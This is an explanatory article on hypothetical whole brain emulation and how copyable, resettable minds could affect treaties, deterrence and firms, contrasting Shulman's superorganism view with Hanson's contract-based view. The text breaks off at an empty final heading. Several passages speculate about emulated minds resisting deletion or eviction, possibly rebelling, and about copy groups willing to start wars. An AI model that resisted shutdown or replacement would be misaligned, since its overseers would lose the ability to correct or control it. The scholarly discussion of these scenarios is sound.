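# Whole brain emulation and the stability of cooperation between states and firms

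## What brain emulation is, and what keeps rivals cooperating

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were good enough, it would remember what the person remembered and act as the person would have acted. Older texts call the result an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, but a few economists and philosophers have asked how such minds would affect relations between states and between firms. Much of what keeps rivals honest today depends on people, and nobody can copy, store or erase a person the way an owner can with software.

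The usual definition of whole brain emulation comes from an Oxford technical report, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In their terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters politically because a government that copied its best negotiator would want the copy to act like her in a crisis that nobody had written about.

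Emulating a brain requires knowing how that individual brain is wired and the rules by which neurons compute and change. The wiring is which neurons connect to which, and through what kinds of synapse (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). To map it, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. The rules describe how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its connections strengthen or weaken with use. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the wiring, the rules and a large enough computer would suffice without any theory of how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already compared emulation to moving a program onto a new machine, which a programmer can do without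 understanding the program so long as she understands the language.

Emulation assumes that the details stop mattering below some level, so that a model of synapses, for example, need not track every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. The rules look like the harder of the two requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm and the fruit fly, and scans of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

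### What a software mind could do that a person cannot

The most consequential property of emulations is that they can be copied. A weapons inspector takes decades to raise and train, but an emulated inspector can be copied in the time it takes to transfer the data, and the copy has the original's skills, memories and loyalties. A ministry with one emulated inspector it trusted could send copies over an ordinary communication line and have five thousand of them at five thousand sites the same afternoon, if it had the computers. The copies would start out identical, but each would then have its own experiences, and its aims and loyalties might move away from those of the original, which is called value drift.

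Saving an emulation means storing a snapshot from which its owner can restart it or make more copies. An emulated soldier destroyed at noon could resume from that morning's snapshot, having lost a few hours of memory. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an employer could save a worker at peak alertness and start a fresh copy from that snapshot for every short job.

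Resetting an emulation returns it to an earlier saved state and erases everything it has experienced since. An emulated inspector could tour a rival's weapons laboratory, report whether the rival had broken the treaty, and then be reset so that it forgot the weapon designs it had seen. A human inspector could only promise to keep them secret. A reset would also undo any change in the emulation's values since the save, along with any doubts it had developed about its orders.

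Deletion ends a copy and frees the computer it ran on. A firm could start a thousand copies of an accountant for one hour's work and then delete them all, whereas a human accountant who loses a job goes on living and keeps what he learned there. Much of the disagreement about emulation and war is over whether the copies would resist being deleted.

On faster hardware, an emulation would experience more subjective time in each hour of clock time. Hanson worked through a case in which an emulation runs about 260 times faster than a human. At that speed, a negotiating team could deliberate for more than eight subjective months and still answer a letter within a day. This advantage might arrive late, since Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than brains if computing power were the bottleneck. An owner could also slow or pause an emulation. An emulated official paused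 for ten years would resume with the knowledge and loyalties she had when she was paused.

De novo AI, meaning AI that is not a copy of any particular brain, shares most of these properties. But an emulation starts out with the character of a known person, which allies and rivals can judge from that person's life.

### Cooperation without a ruler

Within a country, courts and police punish people who break agreements. States have no such authority above them, yet they keep many of their treaties, and political scientists have long wondered why. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod asked under what conditions egoists will cooperate without a central authority, and gave the example of two industrial countries with trade barriers against each other.

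The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians were studying military strategy. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are commonly used payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
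| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the temptation to defect against a cooperator is T = 5, the reward for joint cooperation is R = 3, the punishment for joint defection is P = 1, and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector is S = 0. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

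Repetition changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the defence budgets of military rivals and the prices of two competing firms as cases that a repeated game fits better than a single one. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight of the next round compared with this one. It can be the probability that there will be a next round, or a measure of the players' patience; the algebra is the same. Now suppose that both sides follow a simple and severe rule: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating collects

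3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats now collects 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general form,

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in the round of cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls once punishment begins. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition in rescaled payoffs. With δ at 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. With δ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both sides are defecting, a side that went back to cooperating alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

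Cooperation is harder to sustain when punishment is milder. If joint defection gives each side 2, the threshold rises to two thirds, and if it gives 3, no δ below 1 is enough. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If a cheat collects 5 for k rounds before the other side notices and reacts, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.87 when detection takes five rounds and 0.93 when it takes ten. A known final round rules out cooperation entirely. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat there. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

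Passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is also stable at every value of δ, and theory alone does not settle which outcome the players will reach. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data on 2,415 laboratory subjects from 15 papers and estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round of a game with a somewhat milder temptation than the one above. Among people who had already played many such games, the estimate was about 20% when the chance of another round was 0.105, 50% when it was 0.5 and 81% when it was 0.895. The threshold for that game is one third, so cooperation was sustainable at 0.5, yet about half the players would still have defected in the first round. The theory predicts behavior better below the threshold. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated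 Games*, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium. These were individuals playing for money in a laboratory, and a cabinet on the edge of a war may behave quite differently.

### Deterrence, fear and the singleton

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the victim of cheating surviving to punish it. In war the victim may not survive, which is why strategists treat deterrence separately. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its gain. If an attack would bring a gain G, and the victim would retaliate with probability q and inflict a loss L, the attack is not worthwhile whenever q × L is greater than G. A state that stands to gain 10 and to lose 100 should hold back if it believes the chance of retaliation is above one in ten. A rival can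 undermine deterrence by lowering q, for instance by destroying the victim's weapons in a first strike, or by lowering L, by protecting itself against retaliation.

A state may also attack out of fear, even when it has nothing to gain. A first-strike advantage exists when attacking first leaves a side better off than being attacked. Suppose a state loses nothing in peace, 20 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war the enemy starts. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, it expects to lose 100p by waiting and 20 by striking. Once p passes 0.2, striking looks safer even to a government that wants peace. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's.

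Precautions meant only for defence can raise p. In a security dilemma, one side's defensive measures look threatening and provoke the other side. Missile defence is a familiar example. A state may want only to protect its cities, but if it can shoot down retaliation weakened by its own first strike, it has less to fear from striking first, and its neighbours will plan for that. Backups of an emulated population could look threatening to other states for much the same reason.

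Another way to prevent conflict between rivals is to place a single authority above them. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. The term is broader than "world government". A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity will end up with a singleton, and warned that no outside power could correct one that turned bad.

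### What a treaty and a licence each need

Without a singleton, rivals rely on agreements to cooperate. If two states agree to cap their missiles at 500 each, the cap holds only if each can detect the other's extra missiles, through satellites or inspectors. Each must also be able to tell who committed a violation, which is easy for a silo on national territory but much harder for an act of sabotage that several governments might have ordered. The penalty, usually a matched build-up and perhaps lost trade, has to hurt the people who decided to cheat. The other side also needs time to respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Inspections twice a year allow enough time if that lead takes three years to build, but they are nearly useless if it takes three weeks.

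Commercial agreements have the same requirements. Suppose a chip designer licenses its design to a manufacturer for a fee on each chip, and the manufacturer is tempted to make chips that it does not report. The designer can detect this by auditing the factory or by buying chips on the open market. Attribution may be harder, because the design could have leaked from another licensee or from the designer's own staff. The manufacturer faces damages, the loss of its licence and a worse reputation with other designers, but these penalties must come before it has sold its stock and moved the money. Firms in the same country can take the dispute to a court, but if they are under different governments and neither will enforce the other's judgments, their position is closer to that of the two states.

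Scholars of both kinds of agreement have stressed these practical conditions. Oye's (1985) account of reciprocity between states, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, includes "recognition and control capabilities" alongside the prospect of future dealings. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of economic models, emphasises the information people have and the rewards and punishments available to them. A sanction, meaning a penalty that others impose on a rule-breaker, also requires someone to punish. Identifying that person is seldom difficult among humans, but Hanson (1994) saw that it would be among emulations, and his list of questions for future law included which copies to punish when any one of them commits a crime.

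Hanson's essay in the magazine *Extropy* is an early treatment of what copyable minds would do to society, focused mainly on economics. The technical discussion took its modern form at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended and which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap the following year. Social and economic consequences were deliberately left out of the workshop. Shulman spoke in Oxford in January 2010 on *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and his paper that year addressed war and treaty enforcement. Technical work has continued to avoid such subjects, and when Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the roadmap in 2025, they again left out ethical and social questions.

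## The view that groups of loyal copies would weaken deterrence

Deterrence works on people partly because they do not want to die. Shulman argued in 2010 that ordinary commercial competition among emulations would produce what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations who will each accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims. He thought that such a group, in charge of a country, might start a war that anybody else would be afraid to start.

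### Why accepting deletion would pay

People sleep for about a third of their lives, and for much of the rest they are tired, distracted or bored. An employer who ran only fresh copies of a worker saved at peak alertness would not pay for any of that time. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. Suppose an emulation has to run 24 hours a day but works only eight, at an average of three quarters of its best. The employer gets the equivalent of six hours of peak work for 24 hours of computing. Copies that are always fresh would provide 24 hours of peak work, or four times as much. If each copy lasted an hour, the employer would delete 24 of them a day.

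Resetting copies to a saved state suits some jobs better than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that a trained shop assistant may need to remember only the last twenty minutes, while a writer who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle to finish a book. For jobs in between, an employer could let a copy read the files, save it again, and start later copies from that state. Bostrom also expected some emulations to run for years without resets so that they could keep learning, and the best of them to serve as templates for millions of short-lived copies.

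Shulman expected a larger gain from training. A firm could put thousands or millions of copies of one person through different courses, test them all, delete all but the best performers, and repeat the process with copies of those. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most such alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the search would be practical only if the firm could delete the failures and reuse their computers. If a method worked only on one person's brain, other lineages could not use it, and newcomers would struggle to catch up with a lineage that had a long history of experiments.

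An owner might delete copies without their consent, so the value of that consent depends on the law, as Bostrom saw. If the law forbids deletion without consent, a firm with self-concerned workers has to keep paying for the upkeep of every worker it no longer needs, which gives a firm whose workers volunteer for deletion a very strong advantage. If the law permits it, the advantage is smaller, though volunteers still save their employer the trouble of overcoming resistance and need less supervision. A law meant to protect emulations could thus speed the rise of superorganisms.

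Competition would then favor superorganisms. As long as an emulation earns more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy, so wages fall and rents rise until they are equal. Suppose both settle at $1 an hour. A lineage that produces 20% more can bid up to $1.20 for the same computer, and an ordinary emulation that lives on its wages can no longer afford to run. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become most of the emulated population in an unregulated market. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that shared values take substantial resources to maintain and that contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains.

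### Why anyone would agree to be deleted

On some views of survival, the deletion of one copy among many is a small loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause", in a phrase Shulman quotes, rather than identity. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links join them, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. They are continuous when overlapping chains of such links join them, even if no single link spans the whole period. For example, an old woman who has forgotten being six is still continuous with her six-year-old self if she remembers being forty and, at forty, remembered being six.

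Someone who thinks this way might say that an emulation saved at nine o'clock and deleted at ten has lost only an hour, because another copy started from the nine o'clock state has nearly everything else that mattered. Hanson compared this to waking after a night's drinking with no memory of the evening.

Philosophers are divided on whether a person could survive through a copy. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked them about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. Of 931 respondents, 36.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 31.1% said the person dies, and 32.6% gave some other answer (Carroll 2009, *Who Are You?*). Shulman took this as a sign that many people would accept a broad account of survival. When the survey was repeated in 2020, 40.1% chose death and 35.2% chose survival. This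 is weak evidence that philosophers changed their minds, because the new survey covered a much wider group and excluded anyone who skipped the question from its percentages. The 2020 survey also asked about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, and 54.2% chose death while 27.5% chose survival.

These questions all concern a person and a single successor. The copies that outlive a deleted emulation are more like its siblings, because they branched off from the same original before the emulation's last hour or day began. Shulman acknowledged this difference, and nobody seems to have polled philosophers on the sibling case.

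Majority opinion may not matter much, because a superorganism could start from one willing person. An investor who found one suitable volunteer in ten thousand could copy only that person. But willingness to be copied would be a poor test of suitability. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, observed that egoists who feel no tie to their copies would consent to copying on almost any terms. Their copies would be egoists too, and would presumably resist deletion.

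Others might accept deletion even though they believe it is death. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might also accept deletion to make way for a copy that would do more good.

Even a selfish founder would have a reason to make her copies unselfish. Suppose she is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both because she sees each as her own future. If B later has to choose between a benefit of 10 for itself and a benefit of 30 for C, she would now want B to choose the 30, but a selfish B will take the 10. So before she divides, she would want to train her copies to care about each other, and the experiments described above would help her find out how.

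### From firms to states

A government that disliked superorganisms could ban them on its own territory. Enforcing the ban might require emulated police, and Shulman remarked that they might have to be superorganisms themselves for their values to stay stable. He thought competition from other countries was the greater difficulty. A ban has an economic cost, and in an economy that doubles every few weeks, as he assumed an economy of emulations might, a modest cost soon becomes very large. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and the one that permits superorganisms doubles every three weeks while the one that bans them doubles every four. After a year, the permissive country's economy is about 20 times the size of the other. At annual growth rates of 4% and 3%, a gap of that size would take about 310 years to open.

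The country with the ban could repeal it. If it kept the ban, its rival might become strong enough to disarm it or to spread its own values by force. Each country therefore has a reason to drop its ban once it expects others to drop theirs. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with regulation as the cooperative move. An agreement to keep the bans would need very fast detection of cheating. At the growth rates above, inspectors who came every six months could find that a country that cheated had grown to four and a half times its rival's size. Shulman thought that only some form of global governance, a singleton, could restrain this pressure to deregulate, though he also proposed joint inspection teams as a way to build one.

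How quickly countries would abandon bans depends on the kind of advantage superorganisms have. The peak-state method gives a one-off gain. By the arithmetic above, a country that refused it would fall to a quarter of its rival's output and stay there. A country with allies and good defences might be able to bear that. The gap would keep widening only if the gains compounded, as those from training experiments might as long as firms kept finding improvements. Shulman did not estimate how long that would be.

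### The two-power example

To extend the argument to war, Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals. Whichever power strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

For a self-concerned citizen, attacking means a nine in ten chance of dying. Very few gains from war would be worth that to her, so her side has a strong reason to keep the peace. The superorganism can treat the same losses as a temporary fall in numbers, because each dead member has living copies or saved states from which new ones can start, and the group can build new computers with what it takes from the loser. Shulman concluded that the loss would be no worse for the superorganism than its routine deletion and replacement of members.

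Regrowth would be quick on his assumptions. Getting from 10% back to 100% takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about ten weeks if the economy doubles every three weeks. At 3% growth a year, it would take 78 years. Heavier retaliation would add little time. If it killed 99% of the attacker's members, regrowth would take about 20 weeks, and if it killed 99.9%, about 30.

Fear, like greed, would make a superorganism more likely to attack. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, a state lost 20 by starting the war, and striking looked safer once the chance of an enemy attack passed 0.2. If regrowth cuts that loss to 2, the threshold falls to 0.02, so a superorganism that wanted nothing from its neighbours might still attack one of them on a faint suspicion.

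### How far the example holds

When an employer deletes a copy, the computer is free to run another, but a nuclear strike destroys the computer too. Owners can duplicate and hide saved copies cheaply, but these do nothing until someone runs them. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that manufacturers can add hardware rapidly as long as its output covers the cost of making it. That requires working factories and power stations, so a victim who understood its enemy would aim at those instead of the population. If the surviving tenth of the country contained no chip factory, and building one took a year, recovery would take well over a year instead of ten weeks.

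The example may also understate what an attacker could gain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that an attacker who hacks or replaces a country's digital population while leaving the hardware intact takes over that country's production. Suppose retaliation cut the attacker to a tenth of its original size, but it had captured a fifth of an equally large rival's computers. It would restart at 30% of its original size and need only about 1.7 doublings to recover.

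The argument is harder to make if there is a third power, the same size as the others and growing at the same rate. Ten weeks after the war, the attacker is back to its old size, but the bystander has grown tenfold. The attacker will remain at a tenth of the bystander's size for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Shulman's own reasoning about bans implies that a gap like this can determine which power disarms the other. To make the war worthwhile, the attacker would have to capture a great deal from its victim or be confident that the bystander would leave it alone.

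Which threats would deter the group depends on why its members accept deletion. A member who thinks as Parfit did cares that someone sufficiently continuous with her goes on living, so she would lose little if a rival killed nine tenths of her copies, but everything if it killed them all. Another member might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, for the sake of her country. If that country has human citizens, whom nobody can restore from a saved state, retaliation would destroy what she is willing to die for, and she may be as easy to deter as anyone else. Bostrom and Shulman are more guarded than the 2010 paper was. They expect a military advantage for some superorganisms, "depending on motives", and only where the group can recover and end up better able to achieve its aims.

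Perhaps the members would not be so indifferent to deletion. A worker who agrees to be deleted at the end of a shift loses an hour's memories, and the firm carries on with many near-identical colleagues. Long-running emulations with years of experience would probably make the decisions about war, and the labour market would not have selected them for being calm about deletion. Resets could limit value drift among them, but would also erase some of the experience that qualified them to govern.

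Deterrence might weaken even without superorganisms. Bostrom argued that the threat of killing nine tenths of a digital population would scarcely deter an aggressor that could immediately restore the dead from backups, and that minds with no natural limit to their lives might also tolerate ruined infrastructure. Even a selfish emulation could reason this way if it regarded restoration as survival. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey would disagree that it is, but people who think that uploading is death are unlikely to become emulations by choice.

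A threat to destroy everything would restore some of the lost deterrence, and how much would depend on what the attacker would gain by winning. In an example with two powers of equal size, peace is worth 1 to the attacker, total destruction is worth 0, and q is the chance that the victim retaliates. Victory is worth 1.05 to a self-concerned citizen, and to a superorganism that already has most of what it wants. It is worth 2 to a superorganism whose aims grow in proportion to its resources, because it would end up with twice as much. If a superorganism loses almost nothing from a few weeks' delay, q must exceed the following levels to deter each attacker.

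| Attacker | Retaliation kills 90% | Retaliation destroys everything |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concerned citizens | about 5% | about 5% |
| Superorganism that has most of what it wants | no chance is high enough | about 5% |
| Superorganism whose aims grow with its resources | no chance is high enough | 50% |

In the bottom row, for instance, an attack that risks total destruction is worth 2(1 − q), which is less than the value of peace only when q exceeds 0.5. So a credible threat of total loss would deter a contented superorganism about as well as it deters people, but an expansionist one would accept almost even odds of annihilation. These values are invented, but the ordering does not depend on the exact figures.

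Such a threat would be hard to carry out against saved states. If an attacker keeps copies at ten sites, and the victim has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is about 35%. With fifty sites it is about 0.5%. The victim might do better to target the attacker's territory and computers, since a saved state that nobody will run is harmless. Backups could also protect the victim, though Shulman excluded this by stipulating that the first strike destroys the victim completely. A victim that could restart from hidden copies on an ally's computers would survive to punish the attack.

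### Larger groups and fewer rivals

The bystander is a serious obstacle to the attacker only if the world still has several great powers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason why it might have fewer. Economies of scale encourage firms and states to grow, but the difficulty of managing people with their own interests limits that growth. Members of a superorganism would avoid office politics, work long hours for little pay and need few supervisors. Organisations could therefore become much larger, which he counted among the developments that could lead to a singleton. He allowed that the new technology might instead break up large organisations.

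Bostrom also saw a drawback in building an organisation from copies of one person, because they would all have the same talents. Separate training would help, since one copy of a gifted generalist could learn accounting while another learned electrical engineering, but a rival that recruited from the whole population would still have a wider range of ability. He did not think a superorganism had to be made of copies, however. Its members must all be fully committed to the same goal, so AI systems built from scratch with one final goal would also qualify.

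Size might matter more than willingness to take casualties. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals may be more likely to race for overwhelming military dominance through growth, competing for unclaimed resources in space among other things, than to launch an immediate attack that would bring them heavy losses. The winner could then coerce the others with little loss to itself. It would not need members willing to accept a 90% loss, because its rivals could no longer inflict one.

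## The view that contracts and property would still hold society together

Hanson, an economist, agrees with Shulman that copying would push wages down to about the cost of renting a computer. But he thinks that selfish emulations could run such a world with existing institutions, and that competition would give them little reason to merge into superorganisms. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the resulting society at book length.

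### Why wages would fall while wealth grew

Hanson's 1994 example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. Investors keep paying for copies until the wage falls to the least she will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before. A few people like her would be enough to push wages down this far, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. In the book, Hanson estimated that once a thousand people had become emulations and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

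Total output would still grow. Suppose a million workers each earn $100,000 a year, and the owners of land, factories and other capital together receive the same total as the workers. Suppose also that a hundred times as many workers would produce only ten times as much, because they would share the same land and factories. If an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, copying stops when the wage falls to $10,000.

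| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 100 million |
| Wage per worker | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total wages | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Income from capital | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Total output | $200 billion | $2 trillion |

An original worker who owned an average share of the capital could stop working and still see their income rise from $200,000 a year to $1 million, while one who owned no capital would see theirs fall from $100,000 to $10,000. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify, for instance by trading part of their future wages for shares. He also urged politicians to tax copies and compensate the losers instead of banning copying, though he admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains.

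Low wages would also make some laws easier to enforce. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined emulations that cost $10 a year to run in a market where the wage is $100 a year. Anyone with a hidden computer could make $90 a year from each enslaved copy, and the police might have to inspect every object that could contain a computer. If the wage fell to $11, the gain would be only $1 per copy. Hanson also told Gizmodo, in *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, that a minimum wage could leave the places that adopted it at a competitive disadvantage. Shulman expected bans on superorganisms to fail for the same reason.

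The economist Bryan Caplan thinks slavery would be the normal condition of emulations. He argued on his blog Bet On It that humans would at first decide whose brains to copy, and could choose docile people and treat the copies as slaves. If so, he wrote on Econlib (2016), at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. Hanson replied that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. That is a reason not to capture workers, but it gives an owner who already has slaves no reason to free them. The dispute matters for peace because Hanson's argument depends on emulations being able to own property and make contracts. In 1994, Hanson warned that treating emulations as property would be especially unwise, since slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled.

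### Terms agreed before a life begins

Shulman's employers wanted workers who would accept deletion for the good of the group, whereas Hanson would have workers agree to it by contract. Before being copied, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. The copy will remember agreeing to this. *Shulman On Superorgs* compares this arrangement to that of farmers, who for centuries starved if their land did not feed them. Competition would favor people who accepted such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

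Contracts can also replace unselfishness between copies. In the earlier example of the selfish founder, copy B took a benefit of 10 for itself when it could have given its sibling C a benefit of 30. If the two can make an enforceable deal, C can offer B half of the 30 in return for choosing it. B then has 15 instead of 10, C has 15 instead of nothing, and neither has to care about the other. Hanson added that even a perfectly unselfish group would need property law to stop outsiders from stealing from its members or enslaving them. Once that law exists, applying it inside the group should take little effort compared with instilling shared values.

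A copy's interests change after it signs such a contract. Before copying, accepting the terms is the only way for it to exist, but once its money runs out, it has a strong reason to break them. Shulman raised this problem in a 2008 post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*. According to a summary by MinibearRex (2012), newer models would keep outcompeting older ones, who would resent being evicted and might be smarter, faster and more united than biological humans. A landlord who controls the computer can switch off one tenant who refuses to leave. But if a better model put a million copies of the same person out of work in the same week, they would share a grievance and probably have similar ideas about what to do.

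Older emulations in the book have a gentler option, which is to retire to a slower speed. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so one that costs $10,000 a year at full speed would cost $10 at a thousandth of it. How many could afford this depends on how close wages are to subsistence. Bayesian Investor (2016), in a review also titled *The Age of Em*, complains that Hanson leaves it unclear whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. Even at 1%, a year's work would pay for ten years of retirement at that speed, though the retiree would experience them as less than four days. At 50%, it would pay for 500 years, or about six months of subjective time.

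This view reflects a general preference for law over shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without fearing for their life or property, and would give little thought to the inhabitants' values. He thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. More recently, Salib and Goldstein (2026) have applied a version of this idea to AI systems in general. They use game theory to argue that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma under present law, in which each side does best by disabling the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations already do.

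### The argument from scale

Hanson also doubted that shared values would spread as far as Shulman feared. The cells of one animal work together more closely than the members of a family, and a family more closely than a species. People in a team or firm likewise share aims more than people across a nation or the world. He inferred that sharing values becomes harder as groups grow, because the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and finding and correcting the differences costs money. Copying might make the cooperating group somewhat larger, but he saw no reason for it to reach the size of a civilization. He also objected to Shulman's particular methods, arguing that relying on a single version of a worker would slow innovation and that selecting for loyalty might reduce mental agility.

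Identical values would not guarantee coordination. Two copies of an inspector may both want two sites searched before nightfall. If they cannot communicate, and reason the same way from the same information, they will both go to the same site. Two strangers might choose different sites. Either pair could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule in advance. Coordination is harder in larger groups, because each member knows things that the others do not.

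The pattern is suggestive but weak evidence about emulations. Siblings differ partly because sexual reproduction shuffles genes, and firms have to work with recruits whom somebody else brought up. Copies start without either cause of disagreement, so only later events can divide them. Hanson did allow that if training is expensive, the workers in a whole range of jobs will all be copies of one intensely trained emulation, forming a new kind of large group whose members find it somewhat easier to agree.

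A group the size of a country would be enough for Shulman's war example, even if it didn't span the world, and Hanson's own scenario contains groups that large. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects most emulations to belong to the thousand most successful clans. If there were ten billion emulations, these clans would have up to ten million members each on average, about the population of Portugal. If there were a trillion emulations, the average could be a billion members.

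### Clans, firms and city-states

Hanson put the chance that the book's exact scenario would come true at much less than one in a thousand, in a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on aleph.se. But he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that met his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures. He applied standard social science to a world of cheap emulations, usually assuming competitive markets and light regulation.

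In that world, emulations trust their clans more than people today trust their families. A clan borrows, buys and negotiates wages for its members, and tries to keep them from arguing or competing with each other. Firms are larger and better managed than today's, partly because bosses can run at higher speeds than their staff. Clans also buy shares in the firms where their members work, which gives them a reason to want the work done well.

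These loyalties would also cause trouble, since a manager might promote her own copies over better candidates. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson pointed out that industrial societies had faced this problem with families. Strong clans helped their members cooperate, but also kept them in the same villages and trades and encouraged them to favor relatives over outsiders. Industrial societies needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, so they had to suppress the clans, trading some cooperation for flexibility. He expects the firms and cities of emulations to do the same, and to avoid depending on any one clan. This is his best historical evidence against superorganisms, because it shows an economy giving up close cooperation that was already available. It is weaker evidence about war, where a united clan might be worth the loss of flexibility.

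Most emulations would live in a few large city-states. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more practical there than now, because a ruler could run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in positions of trust. She could also reassure a suspicious citizen without revealing secrets. The ruler and the citizen would each send a copy into a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy would explain her reasons, and only a yes or no from the citizen's copy would come out. Elections with one vote per emulation would work badly, since anyone could make more voters, but votes weighted by speed might work. Shifting coalitions of clans might still dominate politics and make lobbying expensive.

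Hanson lists influences on war that point in different directions. Poverty would make war more likely, and the greater subjective age of most emulations would make it less likely. Large cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Emulations with backups would not need to fear death but would still fear the destruction of war. He does not say how strong any of these effects would be, so the list does not show whether there would be more war overall.

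### Where nobody can enforce a contract

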